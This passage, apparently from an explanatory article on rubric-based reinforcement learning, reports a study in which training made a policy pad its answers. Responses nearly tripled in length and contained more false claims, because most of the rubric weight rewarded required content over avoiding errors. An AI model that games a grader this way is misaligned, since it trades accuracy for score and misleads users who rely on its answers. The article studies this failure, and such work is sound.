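| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The team suspects that the rubrics mainly listed things to include. In a sample of 500 prompts, 90.2% of the weight was for required content, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and 8.6% was for avoiding errors and other faults. Training raised the share of content criteria that responses met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of fault-avoidance criteria they met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Responses grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more false claims.

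These patterns fit the explanation but don't prove it, because the team did not train on rubrics with different weights. The judging instructions may also have exaggerated the decline. Under those instructions, a long list with several errors should score lower than a shorter, fully accurate answer, which counts against the style the policy had learned. On HealthBench questions, the overall rating fell much less, from 4.64 to 4.41.

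Checking some criteria with programs can reduce the verifier's errors. A program can reliably check a word limit, for example, but it cannot add a criterion that the rubric's writer forgot.

For open-ended tasks, these methods can reduce the need for human labels, but they shift the difficulty to the judge and the rubric. A developer can read a rubric and correct a bad criterion. But finding out what the rubric omits requires judging whole answers, and Mahmoud and colleagues relied on language models for that too.
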